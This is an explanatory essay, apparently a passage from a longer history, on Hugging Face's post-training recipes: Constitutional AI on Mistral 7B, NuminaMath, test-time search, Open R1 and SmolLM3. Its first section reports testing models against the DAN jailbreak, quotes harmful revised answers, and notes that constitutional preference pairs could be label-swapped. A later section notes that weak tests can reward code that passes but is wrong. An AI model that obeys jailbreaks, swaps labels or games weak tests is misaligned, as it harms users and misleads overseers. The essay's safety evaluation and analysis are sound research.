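The team answered three months after the handbook with Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), by Shengyi Huang, Tunstall and five colleagues. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model corrects its own answers using a list of principles. The team gave Mistral 7B Instruct, a helpful model with few guardrails, a prompt such as a request for ways to steal a phone from a shop, and the model answered. They then asked it to criticise its answer under one of the principles, for instance whether it encouraged crime, and to rewrite it. The rewritten answer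 can serve as an SFT example, and the two answers together make a preference pair, with the rewritten one as chosen and the original as rejected.

The team took about 42,600 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and used half for SFT and half for preference pairs. The small model used in the procedure tended to begin its revisions with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which would have ended up in the training data, so the team gave it worked examples first. It also sometimes failed to identify answers that broke a principle.

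They next trained the Mistral 7B base model on a mix of UltraChat and the new data, then applied DPO. To measure safety, they gave each model ten held-out prompts and counted the answers that avoided undesirable content. They repeated the test with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asking for safe behaviour. They also tried DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to play a character without rules.

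| Model | Plain prompt | Safety instruction | DAN | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, SFT then DPO | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Constitutional, SFT only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Constitutional, SFT then DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |

The baseline, which lacked this step, gave undesirable answers to half the requests even without a jailbreak. Asking it to behave did not help, but training on the revised answers did, and all of the improvement came from SFT. DPO left all four scores unchanged, although it had made Zephyr more helpful. The model already scored ten out of ten on plain prompts after SFT, so DPO could not have raised that score.

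With only ten prompts, the difference between one and five under DAN could plausibly have arisen by chance, though the difference between five and ten on plain prompts would be unlikely to. The prompts also came from the same collection as the training data, so they are a poor guide to how the model would handle other kinds of harmful requests.

The team found no clear loss of helpfulness. Adding 15% of the new data raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to about 6.38, and adding more raised it further. (They give the 15% as about 32,000 examples, but the SFT half had only 21,300, so the figure should probably be 3,200.) They suspected that the gain came from Mistral 7B Instruct, which had written the revised answers and was a stronger chat model than the one they were training. After DPO the scores varied more, but there was no evidence of a significant drop. However, MT-Bench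 does not test whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is where one would expect this kind of training to do damage.

Because the principles are ordinary text, the team could also change the model's tone by rewriting two of them to ask for sarcasm and humour, in imitation of xAI's assistant Grok. With DPO, this version resisted DAN nine times out of ten, but the team found it too snarky and recommended the SFT version, which resisted seven times. Some of the revised answers in the training data are humorous but no safer. One mocks a person planning to rob a convenience store, then advises that "it's better to do it at night when there's less people around". Another answers a request for a Hispanic word of the day with an insult. The procedure relies on a 7-billion-parameter model to judge its own answers, and it produces tens of thousands of revisions, too many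 for people to read through.

### Tunstall on risk, and the problem of misuse

In his autumn 2023 interview with Learning from Machine Learning, Tunstall joked that his "P doom", his estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, was really high. He then placed himself somewhere between centre left and centre right in the debate about AI's dangers, and said this was partly because he lived in Switzerland.

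He gave a reason for taking each side's worries seriously. He had met a chemist who had tested GPT-4 before its release to see how far it could help someone make dangerous substances. The chemist found that it left out many steps but could look at the result of an experiment and suggest, say, a higher temperature. Tunstall thought this was much closer to consulting an expert than to looking something up. How much it mattered would depend on how good models became at the natural sciences. His other example was social media, where recommendation algorithms had affected democracy in ways nobody intended. Language models might become just as deeply embedded in society and cause harm without any bad actor, through the interaction of complicated systems. He therefore found effective accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible, "too extreme for me".

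He did not apply either example to his own team's recipes, but the one about the chemist is easy to apply. A recipe that makes a model better at following instructions also makes it better at following a criminal's instructions. Each pair in the constitutional dataset contains a harmful answer and a harmless one, so someone could swap the labels and train a model to prefer the harmful answer. Publishing the method cannot prevent this. Training the team's own models to refuse cannot prevent it either, because anyone with the weights can retrain them.

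The team's best reply to this objection is in the constitutional AI post, although Hugging Face did not present it as one. Mistral 7B Instruct was already public and had few guardrails. One of its answers made the team think of personalised scams, and they wanted the community to learn how to add safeguards to open models. On this reasoning, scammers already had a usable model, but small developers who wanted a safer one had no worked example to follow. People outside Hugging Face did use the tutorial. Moodley and Kapros (2025), in *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, describe building on it to try out alternative constitutions, working four or five hours a week for a month. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrowed the tutorial's prompts and its way of making pairs.

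The reply is convincing for scams, because any model that writes fluently can help with them. It is weaker for the kind of help the chemist described. That help becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more skilled, so a recipe that adds to the model's skill gives a malicious user something new.

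## Training reasoning models: distillation, reinforcement learning and search

Zephyr's training depended on GPT-4's judgments of which response was better. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check responses instead, by comparing a model's final answer with the known one or running its code on test cases. Developers can use the results to choose which outputs to keep as training examples or reward during reinforcement learning. The check is imperfect because bad reasoning sometimes leads to the right number, but a confident tone or a longer response doesn't help a model pass.

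### NuminaMath and the first AIMO prize

In early 2024 Tunstall and Beeching joined Numina, a group building open AI for mathematics, to compete for the first progress prize of the AI Math Olympiad (AIMO). Each entry had up to nine hours on one or two ageing graphics cards to solve 50 hidden problems. The problems were as difficult as those in hard high-school competitions, and every answer was a whole number.

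Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* (2024) describes two stages of supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, a base model with extra training on mathematics. The first stage used several hundred thousand problems with step-by-step written solutions. For the second, the team had GPT-4 solve about 60,000 problems by alternating between explanation, Python code and the code's output, and discarded solutions whose final answer was wrong. The second stage raised the model's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, from 56.3% to 68.2%.

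During the competition, the model wrote until it had finished a block of code. A program ran the code and added the output or error message to the text, and the model then continued writing. This cycle could repeat for up to four rounds. The model made 48 attempts at each problem and submitted the most common answer. Voting works because wrong answers tend to scatter, so the correct answer can still win even if the model reaches it only 30% of the time. NuminaMath solved 29 of the 50 problems and won the prize. An early version with only the first stage of training had solved 8 of a different set of 50 problems on the public leaderboard.

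The team also tried reinforcement learning, including PPO. The reward curves looked promising, but the model did not get significantly better, and the runs were slow because the model had to keep generating text. KTO did better, adding a few percentage points on the team's internal tests. For this method, the team sampled four solutions per problem and labelled each as good or bad by its final answer, but they ran out of time to apply KTO to the final model. The winners of the second AIMO prize kept the code execution and used far more data, with 540,000 problems and 3.2 million long solutions (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025, *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*).

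### Spending more computation on each answer

Later in 2024, Beeching, Tunstall and Alexander Rush studied how much a model can gain from extra attempts without further training. Researchers at DeepMind had shown that this could let a small model rival a much larger one, but had released no code. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* describes their replication of this work on 500 problems from MATH.

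A program that hasn't been given the answer can't check which attempts are right, so the team used a process reward model, which estimates after each step of a solution how likely it is to end correctly. Suppose three of a model's six attempts give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, two give 15 and score 0.6 each, and one gives 20 and scores 0.9. Majority voting picks 12. Best-of-N, which takes the highest-scoring attempt, picks 20. Weighted best-of-N adds up the scores for each answer and picks 15. The weighted version consistently beat plain best-of-N, while majority voting improved little after about 64 attempts.

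Beam search uses the scores earlier. The model writes several possible first steps, the reward model scores them, and the model continues only the best ones. The reward model then scores the continuations. With Llama 3.2 1B, beam search with 4 attempts matched best-of-N with 16, and with 16 it matched best-of-N with 256. It did worse on easy problems with large budgets, because the search could narrow to continuations of a single highly scored step. To address this, the team divided the search into separate trees that could not displace each other.

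They got the 3-billion-parameter Llama to outscore the 70-billion one by choosing the best method for each level of difficulty. They seem to have chosen the methods by their accuracy on the same test problems, which would inflate the result. *Reproduce the inference time scaling exp* (2024), an independent rerun of the voting and best-of-N experiments, found that small models gained most but larger ones still scored higher. It also counted the arithmetic, including the reward model's share, and concluded that a larger model could be more accurate with the same amount of computation or less. The rerun's reward model had 8 billion parameters, so scoring a solution from a 1-billion-parameter model would take about eight times as much arithmetic as writing it.

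### Open R1: rebuilding DeepSeek's data

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Anyone could download the weights. In the slides for his May 2025 talk, *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*, Tunstall (2025) lists training code, scaling trade-offs, verifiers and data as missing from the technical report.

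In *Open R1* (2025), Hugging Face planned to reproduce DeepSeek's small distilled models first, then R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, and finally the full training sequence from base model to reasoning model.

For the distilled models, the team needed reasoning traces, meaning the full text of R1's working. They used 512 H100 processors to run R1 on 400,000 problems from a new version of the NuminaMath data, usually twice per problem. A program called Math-Verify then compared the final answers with the reference answers. This is difficult because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 1/√3 and √3/3, and the order of a list matters in some problems but not in others. R1 had at least one verified answer for 55% of the problems. Many reference answers were missing or badly formatted, so the team also used Llama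 3.3 70B to compare a subset of the rejected answers with the references, which recovered 28,000 problems. The resulting dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k, contains 220,000 problems.

Hugging Face announced that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on 94,000 of these problems, matched DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Hugging Face's model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, against 91.6% for DeepSeek's, and both scored 40% on the 2025 AIME, an American math competition. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 36.7% against 43.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30, which is too small to show which model was better. When the team later averaged 64 responses per problem, DeepSeek's model scored 50.8%.

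Strict filtering helped mainly early in training. In a later experiment, Hugging Face started with 200,000 traces and compared training on all of them with training on the 71,200 that both Math-Verify and Llama had accepted. After 40 training steps, the model trained on the filtered set scored 72% on MATH-500, and the other scored 61%. The gap shrank as training went on, and the unfiltered data remained competitive despite its errors. Wrong traces from a strong teacher may therefore still be useful for distillation, as examples of how to reason. The filtered set was also much smaller, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of correct answers from that of having less data.

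Code was harder to check. Codeforces, a programming contest site, shows only test cases of up to about 500 characters, so public datasets lack the long, difficult ones. For seven problems, the team submitted R1 solutions that had passed every public test, and all seven failed on the site. They still used about 100,000 R1 solutions to roughly 10,000 Codeforces problems to train OlympicCoder, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They evaluated the models on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which publishes its full tests. With the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the 32-billion-parameter OlympicCoder beat R1, whose solutions it was trained on, but no model reached the medal threshold. The procedure for choosing submissions gave priority to longer responses, which the team admits may penalise models that don't write out their reasoning.

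In May 2025 the team combined 350,000 verified reasoning traces in mathematics, code and science into a dataset called Mixture-of-Thoughts, and declared the distillation step complete. The model trained on this dataset compares with DeepSeek's as follows.

| Test (score in %) | Open R1's 7B model | DeepSeek's 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.8 | 52.4 |
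| LiveCodeBench | 39.4 | 37.4 |

GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. DeepSeek's model is clearly ahead on MATH-500, but the two models are about equal on the other benchmarks.

### GRPO and the part Open R1 did not finish

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, as Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* notes, first appeared in the company's earlier DeepSeekMath paper. PPO trains an extra model to predict how well a response should score, so that it can tell whether the actual score is good or bad news. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

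advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are correct and each correct one earns a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct solution then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight solutions are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Open R1 therefore includes a tool that measures how often a model solves each problem, so that users can remove problems that are too easy or too hard.

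The team added GRPO to TRL, published training scripts and built reward functions that run code. The weak Codeforces tests are a bigger obstacle in reinforcement learning than in distillation, because rewarding a model for passing them teaches it to write code that passes, even if the code is wrong. In March 2025 the team thought it had the main pieces for reproducing R1-Zero, but in May Tunstall's slides still marked the full sequence as work in progress. A year later the project page listed only distillation as complete. The team's playbook has since described Open R1 more narrowly, as an effort to reproduce DeepSeek's distillation pipeline.

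Other groups got further with reinforcement learning. Interconnects calls Open-Reasoner-Zero the first thorough replication of reinforcement learning on a base model. verl's *Recipe* (2025) reports that DAPO, a modified GRPO, brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to 50% on the 2024 AIME, higher than DeepSeek scored with pure reinforcement learning on a model of that size.

### SmolLM3, stage by stage

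In 2025, Hugging Face applied these methods to a base model of its own, SmolLM3. The previous model, SmolLM2, had up to 1.7 billion parameters. It was trained to chat on SmolTalk, about a million mostly synthetic examples, and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. While developing the SmolLM family, the team found that a science-heavy public dataset made a model answer "How are you?" with equations. They wrote a small set of everyday conversations to fix this, and used it again for SmolLM3.

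SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and two modes, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly, which the user selects with a short command. The Hugging Face playbook quotes Tunstall as promising "an SFT baseline within a day" of the base model being ready. The first baselines each took 30 to 90 minutes on one machine with eight H100s. The team learned from them that the model needed more reasoning ability before SFT, so they went back and added a training stage.

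That stage, mid-training, continues the base model's training on a large amount of material about one skill. The team made five passes over two public collections of reasoning traces, one from Nvidia and one called OpenThoughts. Old processors overheated and forced repeated restarts. When the team tried another way of dividing the work between processors, a bug stored the weights at too low a precision and changed the loss. Adding mid-training before the same SFT still nearly tripled the reasoning mode's scores on the 2025 AIME and LiveCodeBench, and raised its GPQA Diamond score by 10 points. Even the direct mode gained 4 to 6 points on the reasoning tests.

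The team then ran SFT on a data mixture that included Mixture-of-Thoughts. Examples for one mode had little effect on the other, so the team had to supply data for both. The early model stopped reasoning after the first turn of a conversation because its reasoning examples had only one turn. The team fixed this with new multi-turn data. The model also ignored requests to talk like a pirate, and the team found that a bug had deleted the system prompt from every training example. The benchmark scores had not revealed the bug, and they did not change when the team fixed it.

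The team then trained on preferences with anchored preference optimization (APO), in a version called APO-zero:

loss = 1 − σ(β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)]) + σ(β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Unlike DPO, APO-zero treats the two responses separately, so the chosen one has to become more probable and the rejected one less. In Zephyr's log, the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 45 nats on average and that of the rejected one by 83. For a pair with these changes and a β of 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, as if the model had learned the preference almost perfectly, while the APO-zero loss falls only from 1 to 0.99.

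In trials on instruction-following data, APO-zero raised the score on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys precise instructions, by 15 to 20 points. Of the losses the team compared, it also had the best overall effect on other tests. The team used 169,000 pairs for the final run, although much smaller sets also helped. A β of 0.1 worked best, and lower values made the model worse than it had been after SFT. Since β sets how strongly the model is pulled towards the reference, this suggests that the model got worse because it moved too far away. The playbook mistakenly treats the result as evidence for letting the model move further from the reference. In the handbook's sweep, by contrast, the Zephyr model had done best with a β of 0.01.

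The team skipped reinforcement learning before the release, mostly for lack of time, and returned to it afterwards. They used GRPO to train the direct mode, which is meant to answer without extended reasoning, on mathematics problems. Scores rose, but answers also grew longer because the model had started reasoning at length, writing "Wait" and repeatedly double-checking its work. Adding a penalty for answers above 2,500 to 3,000 tokens controlled the length, and the 2025 AIME score was still nearly double that of APO alone. Training both modes together remained unstable because each needed its own penalty.

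### When to distil and when to use reinforcement learning

The playbook recommends distillation if a stronger teacher is available and the student has fewer than about 30 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable rewards, mainly in models above 20 billion. The main evidence comes from the developers of Qwen3, who tried both methods on a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours. On-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own responses and is used in several 2026 recipes, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. That figure excludes the time needed to train the teacher, so the comparison is fair only for those who can download one.

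In spring 2025, Tunstall, posting as lewtun, invited people to help with *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*. He acknowledged DeepSeek's finding that pure reinforcement learning did worse than simple distillation, but cited DAPO's changes to GRPO as a reason to try again. Distillation still had a large lead at 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME in DeepSeek's own tests and 69.7% in Hugging Face's, while DAPO scored 50%.

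However, distillation requires a good teacher model, and the first one has to be trained some other way. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for R1-Zero partly because it had no stronger model to copy. The playbook's size limits also seem too clear-cut, since GRPO nearly doubled a score for the team's own 3-billion-parameter model.

### Testing one change at a time

Most of these lessons come from ablations in which the team changed one thing at a time and kept each change that helped. If two changes help only in combination, a team that tests each alone will reject both. The best learning rate for OlympicCoder was 0.00004, but SmolLM3's early baselines did much worse on the AIME at anything above 0.00001. The team says the best rate depends on the model and on how the training examples are packed together.

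The playbook acknowledges in its discussion of pretraining that the parts of a model "often interact in nonlinear ways", but says nobody has the time or compute to test every combination. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no choices would take 1,024 runs, compared with 11 for a baseline and one change at a time. This argument is convincing for pretraining, since SmolLM3's base model occupied 384 H100s for nearly a month. It is less convincing for SFT, where a run takes 30 to 90 minutes on one machine. Statistical designs can estimate the effects of ten choices in 32 runs without distortion from pairwise interactions, provided that more complicated interactions are small. Those 32 runs would take between 16 and 48 hours.

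### One researcher, one machine

A more direct test of a recipe is whether someone else can use it. In 2026 the company Pluralis published its researcher Shamane Siri's account of following a SmolLM3-style recipe on one machine with eight A100 processors. Pluralis develops ways to train models on computers connected over the internet, so it has an interest in showing that people outside the big laboratories can do this work.

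In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri introduces the project as a test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, but the experiments use the 1-billion-parameter one. The mid-training, SFT and preference data came from SmolLM3. For reinforcement learning, Siri used variants of GRPO on about 200,000 mathematics problems processed by Open R1. The scores below are percentages, and the ranges cover different figures or modes that Siri reports. GSM-Plus is a harder version of the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

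| After each stage | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Mid-training | 34 | 26 | 26 | 15 |
| SFT | 36–37 | 28 | 27 | 46–52 |
| APO | 37 | 27 | 21–26 | 55–61 |
| Reinforcement learning (best run) | 72 | 60 | 27 | 57 |

The results broadly agree with the playbook. Mid-training gave the model most of its early mathematical ability, and SFT taught it to follow instructions. Siri treats the fall on GPQA Diamond after APO as a regression, but random guessing on its four-option questions would score 25%, so the model probably never did much better than chance. The gains from reinforcement learning are far too large to be noise, though they occurred only in mathematics, the only subject Siri rewarded.

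The preference stage differed from the original. The reference model took up memory, and the A100s had only 40 gigabytes each, so Siri cut the maximum length of an example from 24,576 tokens to 8,192 and dropped the longer ones. Many of the dropped examples were reasoning examples, so it is hard to say whether APO or the missing data held back the mathematics scores. The whole project took one person a matter of weeks. Reinforcement learning, which SmolLM3 had skipped, took longer than the other three stages combined.
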